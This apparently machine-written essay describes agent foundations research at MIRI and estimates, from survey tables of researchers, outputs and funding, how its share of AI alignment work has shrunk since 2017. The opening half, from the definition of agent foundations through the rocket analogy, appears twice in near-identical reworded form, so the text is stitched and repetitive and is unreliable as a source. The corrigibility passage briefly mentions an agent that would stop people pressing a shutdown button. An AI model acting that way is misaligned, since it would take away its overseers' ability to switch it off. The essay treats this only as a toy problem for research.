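# The decline of agent foundations as a share of AI alignment research since 2017

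## What agent foundations research is and why it was thought necessary

Agent foundations is the part of AI alignment that uses mathematics and philosophy to study what it means for a system to reason, make decisions and pursue goals. The machine-learning paper *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) defines the alignment problem as how to create agents that behave in accordance with their users' intentions. Most alignment researchers now work on this problem by experimenting on existing AI systems. Agent foundations researchers instead study idealised agents, mostly on paper, because they think nobody understands agents well enough yet to state the problem properly.

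The research centred on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which released its technical agenda in December 2014. Agent foundations made up a large part of alignment work in those years but makes up a small part now.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the agent foundations agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they divide the job of building one into three problems: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make sure the agent cooperates while people fix the mistakes that early versions are bound to contain.

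The question about goals led to work on value learning, in which a system infers what people care about from examples. The question about mistakes led to work on corrigibility, which means that an agent lets people correct it or switch it off. In one toy version, the task is to write down preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button, but has no reason to press the button itself or to stop people from pressing it. Most of the agenda went to the question about reliability, because it had the most problems researchers could start on right away. MIRI called this part highly reliable agent design (HRAD), and it has four topics.

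### The four problems

Standard theories of rational action treat the agent as if it were outside its world. *Embedded Agency*, by the MIRI researchers Demski and Garrabrant (2019), illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about himself, since he isn't in the game. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal agent, is like Alexei. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it can't be part of any of the worlds it considers.

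Real agents are more like Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is smaller than it, so no complete model of it fits in her head. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can alter herself, and parts of her can end up working against each other. Embedded agency is the study of agents in Emmy's position. Suppose a construction crew will read a map of an unfinished road and then build the road to contradict it. No map of that road can be accurate. An agent whose predictions are part of the world it predicts can run into the same trouble. Bayesian reasoning, the standard account of how to learn from evidence, is not much help, because many of its guarantees assume that the true world is among the possibilities the reasoner starts with.

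Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but take too much computation to work out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the 87,653rd digit of pi. Someone who hasn't computed it should give a probability of about 10 per cent that it is a 7, since there are ten digits and no reason to favour any of them. Probability theory does not allow this answer. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, and every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". An ideal reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is something else, the same reasoner must give the 7 a probability of zero. Every real reasoner is somewhere in between, which the theory does not allow. The paper offers a partial solution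 called logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. These probabilities improve before anyone proves or refutes the statements.

Decision theory is about which of the available actions is best. The obvious method is to work out what would happen after each action and choose the one with the best result. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a deterministic agent will only ever take one action, so "what would happen" after any other is a question about something impossible. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Each of the two players can cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the agent treats the copy's move as fixed, defecting looks better. But the copy runs the same program and will make the same move, so either both cooperate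 or both defect, and cooperating is better. A good theory of decisions has to account for this logical link, but it is hard to say what the link consists of. For example, it is unclear whether a program still counts as a copy if it is written in a different language, or if it makes the same move only 98 per cent of the time.

The last topic is Vingean reflection, which concerns how an agent can trust a more capable successor, or its own more capable future self. It is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. People often rely on this kind of trust on a small scale. Someone visiting a new city plans the drive beforehand but leaves the steps she will take there to her later self. An AI system that builds a smarter successor has to extend this trust much further, because it can't check what the successor would do in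 every situation. If it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter. The system also can't justify its trust by arguing that its own reasoning is sound and the successor reasons the same way, because in formal logic a system that trusts its own conclusions like this becomes inconsistent. But an agent that trusts its future self for no reason can put off a task forever, since it can always do it later.

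### How an agent can reason its way to $5 instead of $10

Demski and Garrabrant show that reasoning about actions an agent won't take can go wrong even in a very simple program. In their example, an agent must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and cares only about how much money it gets.

The world in this example is a short program that pays out 10 if the agent takes the 10 and 5 if the agent takes the 5. The agent is also a program, and it can read the source code of both programs. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it proves such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

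One would expect it to find no such proof and take the 10. In fact, if it searches for long enough, it always takes the 5. The culprit is this statement, which we can call P:

> If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10 it gets $0.

Two bits of logic are needed to see why. First, a statement of the form "if X then Y" counts as true whenever X is false. Second, there is Löb's theorem, from 1955: if a formal system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", the theorem reads □(□P → P) → □P. The argument goes like this:

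1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent, if it searches long enough, finds it.
2. According to P, the 5 yields $5 and the 10 yields nothing. So x is greater than y, and the agent takes the $5.
3. The world pays out $5, so the first half of P is true. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half begins with a false "if" and is true as well. So P is true.
4. A proof of P would therefore make P true. The agent has both programs' source code and can go through steps 1 to 3 itself, so it can prove this.
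5. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P.
6. It finds the proof and takes the $5.

This reasoning contains no mistake. P is even true, but only vacuously, because the agent never takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious. Giving the agent more time to think does not help, because it uses that time to find the proof.

They admit the example is a little rigged. The program looks for a reason to take the 5 and takes the 10 if it finds none. With the two bills swapped in the code, the same reasoning leads to the 10. An agent that acts on the shortest proof it can find about either bill also does fine here. But if the world is replaced with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, the shortest proof is spurious again.

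Another popular fix is to add some uncertainty, since real hardware can fail. But an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces this problem can still go wrong within that 95 per cent. Uncertainty can also give an agent silly expectations. For example, an agent that nearly always turns left might believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case many other things would go badly too. It would then keep turning left for a bad reason. Forcing the agent to try each action at random now and then gives it real data, but only about what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is a superb judge of character. He might get away with a single random theft, but he wouldn't get the job if he were the sort of person who steals.

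The case interests Demski and Garrabrant because the agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger sum, yet the available theories can't explain how it should do so. They explicitly say they aren't worried that future machines will pick the smaller sum. People pick the $10 without any trouble, but nobody has managed to write down how they do it.

### Why MIRI wanted the theory first

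A puzzle about two banknotes is far removed from any AI product, so MIRI needed an argument for doing such work early. Soares and Fallenstein start from an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in 2002, in which a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, had to make an oscillator. It turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. This could not have happened in a simulation that included only the features of the board that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that good behaviour in tests is not enough evidence to rely on a system smarter than its designers. The designers also need to know exactly what problem the system should solve and why this particular system will solve it. Researchers can work on specifying the problem now, but explaining why a particular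 system will solve it has to wait until such systems exist.

Soares and Fallenstein use computer chess to illustrate how theory can guide practice. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mere machine could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the tree of possible games. The full tree is far too big to build, but programmers can understand their practical shortcuts as approximations of that search. Without the ideal, they would have had little reason to trust any of the shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein concede that in many fields the application came before the theory, and that their own early work might turn out to be irrelevant. They thought the risk was worth taking when mistakes could do so much harm.

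MIRI later called its aim "deconfusion". Nate Soares, writing for the institute in 2018, defined this as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity. At ten, he was as confused as the best mathematicians of 1700 about questions such as how eight plus infinity could still be infinity. By twenty he no longer was, because later mathematicians had worked out coherent concepts that he could simply learn. Maxwell similarly condensed hundreds of pages of Faraday's notes on electromagnetism into three lines. Soares suspected that AI researchers' concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" were still confused.

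Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made the point with a story, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, about a world that wants to land on the Moon before anyone has discovered Newtonian mechanics or calculus. Its people can build things that fly, but they don't know how objects move far above the ground, so they don't know where to point the rocket. Their mathematicians therefore study an imaginary cannonball that circles the Earth over and over. An earlier essay with the same analogy, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, separates aiming the rocket from reaching escape velocity safely and from choosing where to land.

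I think the analogy is good at conveying what kind of work MIRI had in mind and rather poor at conveying the urgency.

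## What agent foundations research is and why it was thought necessary

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what it means for a system to reason, make decisions and pursue goals. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a machine-learning paper, defines the alignment problem as how to create agents that behave in accordance with their users' intentions. Most alignment researchers now work on that problem by experimenting on existing AI systems. Agent foundations researchers instead study idealised agents, mostly on paper, because they think nobody yet understands agents well enough to state the problem properly.

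The research centred on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which released its technical agenda in December 2014. Agent foundations made up a large part of alignment work in those years but now makes up a small part.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the agent foundations agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they divide the problem of building one into three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make sure the agent cooperates while people fix the mistakes that early versions are bound to contain.

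The question about goals led to work on value learning, in which a system infers what people care about from examples. The question about mistakes led to work on corrigibility, the property of an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off. One toy problem is to write down preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button, but has no reason to press the button itself or to stop others from pressing it. Most of the agenda addressed the question about reliability, because it offered the most problems researchers could start on immediately. MIRI called this part highly reliable agent design (HRAD), and it has four topics.

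### The four problems

Standard theories of rational action treat the agent as separate from its world. *Embedded Agency*, by the MIRI researchers Demski and Garrabrant (2019), illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about himself, since he isn't in the game. AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal agent, is also outside its environment. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it.

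Real agents are more like Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is smaller than that environment, so she can't hold a complete model of it in her head. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can alter herself, and parts of her can end up working against each other. Embedded agency is the study of agents in Emmy's position. Their predictions are part of the world they predict, so they can face situations where any prediction they make causes events that prove it wrong. Bayesian reasoning, the standard account of how to learn from evidence, doesn't help them much, because many of its guarantees assume that the true world is among the possibilities the reasoner starts with.

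Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too much computation to work out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the 87,653rd digit of pi. Someone who hasn't computed it should give a probability of about 10 per cent that it is a 7, since there are ten digits and no reason to favour any of them. Probability theory does not allow this answer, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact is a mathematical truth, and every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". An ideal reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoner must give the 7 a probability of zero. Real reasoners fall between these extremes, and the theory does not cover them. The paper offered a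 partial solution called logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that improve before anyone proves or refutes the statements.

Decision theory is about which of the available actions is best. The obvious method is to work out what would happen after each action and choose the one with the best result. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a deterministic agent will only ever take one action, so "what would happen" after any other is a question about something impossible. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the agent treats the copy's move as fixed, defecting is better. But the copy runs the same program and will make the same move, so either both cooperate or both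 defect, and cooperating is better. A good decision theory has to account for that logical link, and it is hard to say what the link consists of. For example, it is unclear whether a program still counts as a copy if it is written in a different language, or if it makes the same move only 98 per cent of the time.

The last topic is Vingean reflection, which concerns how an agent can trust a more capable successor, or its own more capable future self. It is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. People often trust their future selves on a small scale. Someone visiting a new city, for example, plans the drive beforehand but trusts herself to work out each step once she is there. An AI system that builds a smarter successor has to extend this trust much further. It can't check what the successor would do in every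 situation, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter. It also can't argue that the successor's reasoning is sound because it matches its own, since a formal system that trusts its own conclusions in this way becomes inconsistent. But an agent that trusts its future self for no reason can put off a task forever, because it can always do it later.

### How an agent can reason its way to $5 instead of $10

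Demski and Garrabrant show that the problem of reasoning about actions an agent won't take can make even a very simple program fail. In their example, an agent has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and its only goal is to get as much money as possible.

In this example, the world is a short program that pays out 10 if the agent takes the 10 and 5 if it takes the 5. The agent is also a program, with access to its own source code and the world's. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

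One would expect it to find no such proof and take the 10. In fact, if it searches for long enough, it always takes the 5. The culprit is this statement (call it P):

> If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10 it gets $0.

Seeing why takes two bits of logic. A statement of the form "if X then Y" counts as true whenever X is false. And there is Löb's theorem, from 1955: if a formal system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. In symbols, with □ for "there is a proof that", the theorem reads □(□P → P) → □P. The argument goes like this:

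1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent, if it searches long enough, finds it.
2. According to P, the 5 yields $5 and the 10 yields nothing. So x is greater than y, and the agent takes the $5.
3. The world pays out $5, so the first half of P is true. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half begins with a false "if" and is true as well. So P is true.
4. A proof of P would therefore make P true. The agent has both programs' source code and can go through steps 1 to 3 itself, so it can prove this.
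5. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P.
6. It finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent's reasoning contains no mistake. P is vacuously true, because the agent never takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Giving the agent more time to think does not prevent the problem, because the agent uses that time to find the proof.

They admit the example is a little rigged. The program looks for a reason to take the 5 and falls back on the 10, and if the two bills are swapped in the code, the same reasoning leads to the 10. An agent that acts on the shortest proof it can find about either bill also chooses correctly here. But if the world is replaced with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, the shortest proof is again a spurious one.

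Another popular fix is to add some uncertainty, since real hardware can fail. But an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces this problem can still go wrong inside the 95 per cent. Uncertainty can also produce unreasonable expectations. An agent that nearly always turns left might believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then keep turning left for a bad reason, because it associates turning right with everything else that such damage would cause to go wrong. One can instead force the agent to try each action at random now and then, but this only gives it data about what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine somebody applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who is a superb judge of character. The applicant might get away with a single random theft, but he would not get the job if he were the sort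 of person who steals.

The two explicitly deny worrying that future machines will make this mistake. The case interests them because the agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger sum, yet the available theories still can't explain how it should. People pick the $10 without any trouble, but nobody has managed to write down how they do it.

### Why MIRI wanted the theory first

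A puzzle about two banknotes is far from any AI product, so MIRI had to argue that such work should come early. Soares and Fallenstein start from an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in 2002. A genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, was supposed to make an oscillator. It turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. This could not have happened in a simulation that included only the features of the board that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein argue that good behaviour in tests is not enough reason to trust a system smarter than its designers. The designers also need to know exactly what problem the system should solve and why this particular system will solve it. Researchers can work on specifying the problem now, but explaining why a system will solve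 it has to wait until such systems exist.

Soares and Fallenstein use computer chess to explain why theory might need to come before application. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the tree of possible games. The full tree is far too big to build, but the idealised player gives programmers a standard for their practical shortcuts to approximate. Without it, they would have had little reason to trust those shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein concede that in many fields the application came before the theory, and that their own early work might turn out to be irrelevant. They thought the risk was worth taking because mistakes could do so much harm.

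MIRI later called its goal "deconfusion", which Nate Soares, writing for the institute in 2018, described as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He writes that at ten he was confused about infinity, including how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and that the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about it too. At twenty he was no longer confused, even though he hadn't become a better mathematician than they were, because others had since worked out coherent concepts that he could learn. Maxwell similarly condensed hundreds of pages of Faraday's notes on electromagnetism into three lines. Soares suspected that AI researchers were still confused in this way about "optimization" and "aiming".

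Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued for this research with a story, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, about a world that wants to land on the Moon before anyone has discovered Newtonian mechanics or calculus. Its people can build things that fly, but they don't know how objects move far above the ground, so they don't know where to point the rocket. Their mathematicians study an imaginary cannonball that circles the Earth over and over. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, an earlier essay, uses the same analogy and distinguishes aiming the rocket from reaching escape velocity safely and from choosing where to land.

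The analogy conveys what kind of work MIRI had in mind better than it conveys the urgency. Rocket engineers can lose a few rockets and learn from the wreckage, and it's fair to ask why AI engineers couldn't do the same. Daniel Dewey, who led the work on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave the missing part in 2017. He and his colleagues had put more than a hundred hours into detailed versions of the case for HRAD, found that none of them captured MIRI's views very well, and fell back on a simple one:

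1. Advanced AI systems will have a huge impact on the world, and with many plausible systems nobody will be able to intervene once they are capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make lots of mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. So without such a description a catastrophe is likely, and the right way to advanced AI starts with understanding what good reasoning and decision-making are.

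The argument is that a general understanding is the best protection against mistakes nobody has thought of, so it doesn't depend on any particular failure scenario. Dewey compared HRAD to basic science, which has often uncovered important truths that nobody could have predicted and also gives engineers a language for stating guarantees.

Dewey accepted much of this argument, including that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. This is weaker than the claim in step 3 that even minor mistakes would probably be catastrophic. Step 4 is also open to question. One can agree that people should understand what they are building and still doubt that MIRI's kind of theory will provide that understanding. Dewey doubted it, mainly because he thought early advanced AI would not fit HRAD's formalisms.

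MIRI never meant these theories as a blueprint for an AI system, so it would be unfair to fault them for not providing one. Soares wrote that solutions wouldn't directly tell anyone how to build an aligned system, and that machine-learning researchers weren't supposed to find logical induction useful in their daily work. He was excited that someone could now write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could do a few years earlier. Demski and Garrabrant compare themselves to a theoretical computer scientist whose programmer colleague objects that an abstract model would take far too long to run. The theorist never planned to run the model, but studies it to understand something that will also be true of the programs people do run.

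### Two senses of the term

In a July 2016 note added to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI explained that adding the words "agent foundations" to the agenda's title would help distinguish the agenda from a second one, on value alignment for advanced machine learning, which MIRI planned to pursue in parallel. In this narrow sense, agent foundations means the 2014 agenda and its direct descendants, such as embedded agency. Embedded agency covers mostly the same problems and adds subsystem alignment, the problem of how an agent can avoid producing parts with goals of their own.

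In the broad sense, agent foundations covers any research that aims at a foundational theory of agency, whoever does it and whatever methods they use. The size of the decline depends a lot on whether one uses this sense or the narrow one. Narrow agent foundations is close to being MIRI's own programme, so a change of plan there is enough to shrink it. Broad agent foundations also includes research by people who have never worked on a MIRI problem, which can continue when MIRI's stops.

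The programme MIRI began in 2017 is hard to classify. It looked for new foundations for optimisation by writing software as well as proving theorems, and Soares called it "quite contiguous" with the older research. It falls outside the narrow sense of agent foundations, so by that definition part of MIRI's effort left the field in 2017, but there is a decent argument that it still fits the broad sense.

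## How large its share of alignment research was and is

The share is a fraction, with the effort that goes into agent foundations on top and all technical alignment effort underneath. One can count both in people, papers or money. If A stands for agent foundations, T for the whole field, and 0 and 1 for an earlier and a later year, then:

> (share in year 1) / (share in year 0) = (A₁ / A₀) / (T₁ / T₀)

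The share falls whenever agent foundations grows more slowly than the field. If 10 of 20 alignment researchers work on agent foundations, and ten years later 20 of 500 do, their number has doubled but their share has fallen from 50 per cent to 4 per cent. In practice, researchers have left agent foundations and many others have joined the rest of the field, both of which lower the share.

### Counting people

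The most detailed counts come from a yearly survey that lists the research agendas in technical AI safety and estimates how many people work on each. A researcher who signs himself Gavin wrote the 2023 edition, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) followed. They count in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full working time. The 2024 reviewers spent about an hour on each entry and say they specialize in almost none of the work they covered.

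None of the surveys uses the narrow and broad senses of agent foundations, so choosing which entries belong requires judgment. The table below uses a fairly generous reading of the broad sense, which includes everything the 2023 and 2024 editions list under "understanding agency", the work on corrigibility, concepts and the learning-theoretic agenda, and the nearest equivalents from 2025. The last column gives the number of papers and posts in *Theory*, the 2025 survey's page on theoretical work.

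| Agenda | FTEs 2023 | FTEs 2024 | FTEs 2025 | Outputs 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations, under that name or nearly | no entry | 2 | no estimate | 10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents and of what aligns them) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Natural abstractions (whether different minds learn the same concepts) | 2 | 1–10 | 1–10 | 10 |
| Behaviour alignment theory (proofs about power-seeking and corrigibility) | 3 | 1–10 | 1–10 | 10 |
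| Other corrigibility | no entry | no entry | 1–10 | 9 |
| Tiling agents (whether an agent stays aligned when it modifies itself) | no entry | no entry | 1–10 | 4 |
| Causal models of agents | 4–8 | 1–10 | no entry | – |
| Hierarchical agency (agents made of smaller agents) | 4 | 1–10 | no entry | – |
| Shard theory (agents as bundles of competing influences) | 4 | 1–10 | no entry | – |
| Understanding optimisation | no estimate | 1–10 | no entry | – |
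| Boundaries between agents and their environment | 1 | 0.5 | no entry | – |
| Three small projects on idealised planners, disempowerment and prediction | 5 | no entry | no entry | – |
| Sum | 25–29 | 11.5–65.5 | 7–43, plus agent foundations | 49 |

The sum for 2024 is a range so wide that the number of people could have more than halved or more than doubled since 2023. Most of that spread comes from the reviewers' estimate of 1–10 for almost every small group. There is some reason to think the true numbers are near the bottom of those ranges. Alex Altair, who runs Dovetail, the group in the first row, replied to the reviewers' estimate of 1–10 that the number was 2, averaged over the year. If the other six ranges each stand for about three people, the 2024 total is about 24, much the same as in 2023.

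The survey also lists theoretical work that the table leaves out because it isn't mainly about agency. In 2023 this included 22 FTEs on cooperation and conflict between AI systems, 11 at Conjecture, a company that wanted to build AI that imitates human reasoning, and a few people on formally verified AI. Including all of it raises the total for theory to between 67 and 71 FTEs.

The entries with numbers in the 2023 edition add up to about 500 FTEs, plus roughly 1,000 more if one includes the people who adjust the behaviour of language models by training on their outputs. These are mostly the post-training teams at AI companies. Gavin files them under prosaic alignment, though he calls it "not really an agenda" and says he hasn't seen any of these groups state the theory of change that he attributes to them. Agent foundations in the broad sense is therefore 5 to 6 per cent of the field without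 the post-training teams and about 2 per cent with them.

The same sum for 2024, without those teams, gives 550 to 1,350 FTEs. If all the estimates err in the same direction, the broad share is 2 to 5 per cent. If the estimates for agent foundations are all too low and the others all too high, or the reverse, the share could be anywhere from 1 to 11 per cent.

Agent foundations in the narrow sense is harder to measure from the list, because the 2023 edition has no entry for MIRI and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists "MIRI Agent Foundations" among its inactive projects. The 2024 edition describes MIRI as a governance organisation and notes that some of the people continue to work on alignment elsewhere. Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, appear under other headings, Critch under boundaries and Taylor under methods that stop an AI from optimising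 too hard. The closest thing to a direct descendant of MIRI's programme is probably Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which MIRI helped to fund in 2023. That agenda and Dovetail together had 5 FTEs in 2024, less than 1 per cent of the field on any reading.

The 2025 review gives no headcount for agent foundations, the most relevant entry here. Its other eight theory entries total 14 to 73 FTEs. For comparison, the review estimates that 30 to 60 people work on data attribution alone, which studies which training examples caused a model to behave as it does. All the entries on interpretability, which tries to work out what goes on inside trained models, total about 380 to 930.

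### Counting papers and money

The surveys also list each agenda's outputs, mostly papers and blog posts, which give a rough check on the headcounts. *Methodology*, the page on how the 2025 survey was made, compares that survey's roughly 800 links with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023, though it says elsewhere that about 700 were included. The third measure in the table below is publicly announced funding for 2023–4, which the 2024 edition gives where the reviewers could find it.

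| Year | Measure | Agent foundations | Whole field | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | FTEs, broad sense, without post-training teams | 25–29 | about 500 | 5–6% |
| 2023 | FTEs, broad sense, with post-training teams | 25–29 | about 1,500 | about 2% |
| 2023 | Outputs, broad sense | about 25 | about 200 | about 12% |
| 2024 | FTEs, broad sense, without post-training teams | 11.5–65.5 | 550–1,350 | 1–11% |
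| 2024 | FTEs, broad sense, with post-training teams | 11.5–65.5 | 1,550–2,350 | 0.5–4% |
| 2024 | FTEs, narrow sense, without post-training teams | 5 | 550–1,350 | under 1% |
| 2024 | Outputs, broad sense | about 24 | about 300 | about 8% |
| 2024 | Announced funding, broad sense | $0.76 million | about $98 million | 0.8% |
| 2025 | Outputs, broad sense | 49 | 700–800 | 6–7% |
| 2025 | Outputs, agent foundations entry alone | 10 | 700–800 | just over 1% |

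The output shares are higher than the headcount shares, partly because a blog post by one theorist counts for as much as a paper with twenty authors. I wouldn't put much weight on the 2023 figure of 12 per cent, which is inflated because 11 of the 25 outputs counted come from the entry on optimisation, where Gavin included several papers on how machine-learning systems exploit flawed goals.

Funding is more lopsided. Of the $0.76 million, $581,000 went to shard theory, which the 2024 reviewers describe as "now more of an empirical ML agenda". The learning-theoretic agenda received $123,000 and Dovetail $60,000. For the same period, the reviewers found $10.3 million for FAR, a nonprofit that works largely on the robustness of AI systems, and $18 million for an academic safety engineering programme that the US National Science Foundation runs with Open Philanthropy. The total of $98 million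 excludes Anthropic's $4 billion, because nobody outside the company knows how much of that went to safety, and whatever other AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Including the safety spending of all these companies would make the share for agent foundations smaller still.

Several of the measures differ by a factor of five or more, mostly because they define agent foundations differently. In 2023, with post-training teams excluded from the field, the learning-theoretic agenda alone was 0.4 per cent of it and the whole theory section was about 14 per cent. Including or excluding those teams changes the share by a factor of three. Other choices matter less. Gavin counts researchers at Anthropic and DeepMind twice, under interpretability and under their employers. Dropping his whole section on organisations with miscellaneous efforts removes this double counting, along with much else,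 and raises the broad share in 2023 from 5–6 per cent to 7–8 per cent. Excluding the people who test what models can do, whose work Gavin calls safety but not alignment, raises it by less than one point.

The post-training number is very uncertain. The 2023 edition gives about 1,000 people, the 2024 edition more than 1,000, and the 2025 edition more than 500 "in some sense". The companies probably didn't halve these teams in a year, so the change is mostly in how the reviewers guessed.

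### What the surveys miss

The counts could easily understate agent foundations. The 2024 reviewers used only public information, and they admit that they missed exploratory research and work without a manifesto. *Methodology* says that the 2025 survey mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems one can already write a paper about. Many problems in agent foundations aren't at that stage yet, so the survey would miss someone who spent a year trying to understand optimisation and published nothing. Gavin didn't look for secret work either, which matters for any estimate of the years after 2018, when MIRI kept most of its results private.

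They also miss a lot of machine-learning research. For 2025 the reviewers went through every post on the Alignment Forum, a website where many agent foundations researchers publish. For academic papers they relied mainly on searches for "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, plus the publications of about 120 safety researchers. They would have missed a paper on making a model follow instructions more reliably if it used none of those phrases and its authors weren't on the list. Gavin likewise left out academics who don't describe their work as alignment.

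The second gap is probably larger, since there are far more machine-learning researchers than theorists of agency. If so, the true share of agent foundations is lower than the tables suggest. But this assumes that any research that makes models behave better counts as alignment, whatever its purpose. Counting only work by people trying to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI would exclude much of that research, and might reasonably give a higher share than the tables do.

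### The early years

The surveys start in 2023, so they don't give the share for 2014 to 2017, but Gavin introduces his theory section by remarking that theory "used to be all we could do". He entered the field around 2018, when people warned him that it had no settled paradigm yet, and he writes that the active agendas changed completely over the next five years. His remark covers all kinds of theory, not only MIRI's. It also can't be literally true of the years just before he arrived, because MIRI was planning a second agenda on machine learning by the middle of 2016. Still, it suggests that theory had been more than a minor interest in the field.

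Agent foundations in the narrow sense was less than 1 per cent of the field in 2024. Its share has fallen more than fiftyfold if it was half the field in 2015, and still more than tenfold if it was only a tenth.

The decline is less certain if agent foundations is defined broadly, to include agency research of all kinds. That research made up at most 11 per cent of the field in 2024. If it started at half the field, its share has fallen by a factor of at least four and a half. If it started at a tenth, its share may not have changed. A tenth seems much too low to me, given how small the field was and how much of it MIRI made up, but both starting shares are assumptions.

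### Whether the number of people fell too

Under the narrow definition, agent foundations' share of alignment research fell between 2017 and 2023. MIRI moved researchers from agent foundations to its new programme, while machine-learning researchers entered alignment in large numbers.

The number of people working on agent foundations in the broad sense probably rose over the same period. The 2023 count of 25 to 29 FTEs excludes anyone still working inside MIRI, yet it is larger than MIRI's research staff in 2015. People elsewhere, some of them at universities and DeepMind, had started their own lines of work, such as natural abstractions, shard theory and the causal modelling of agents. The broad share still fell, because these groups added perhaps a few dozen people while the rest of the field added hundreds, or more than a thousand if post-training teams are counted.

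Agent foundations in the narrow sense lost its original home between 2023 and 2024, when MIRI's work on it was added to the "graveyard" of discontinued research. The number of people working on agent foundations in the broad sense may have risen or fallen over that period, and about 24 is only a rough guess.

The learning-theoretic agenda had 3 FTEs in both 2024 and 2025. *Methodology* puts the growth of the field at around 20 per cent a year, so the agenda's share fell by about a sixth even though its size did not change. At that rate, any group that stays the same size loses half its share in a little under four years and four fifths in nine.

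The picture is slightly better when measured by outputs. The broad count roughly doubled from 24 in 2024 to 49 in 2025, although its share slipped from about 8 per cent to 6 or 7. Some of that doubling reflects a more thorough search, as the reviewers acknowledge. If the field had grown by 20 per cent a year, the 200 links in 2023 would have become fewer than 300 in 2025, but the survey has around 800. The reviewers also reorganised their categories, so papers that would have gone under hierarchical agency or causal models in 2024 may now be listed elsewhere.

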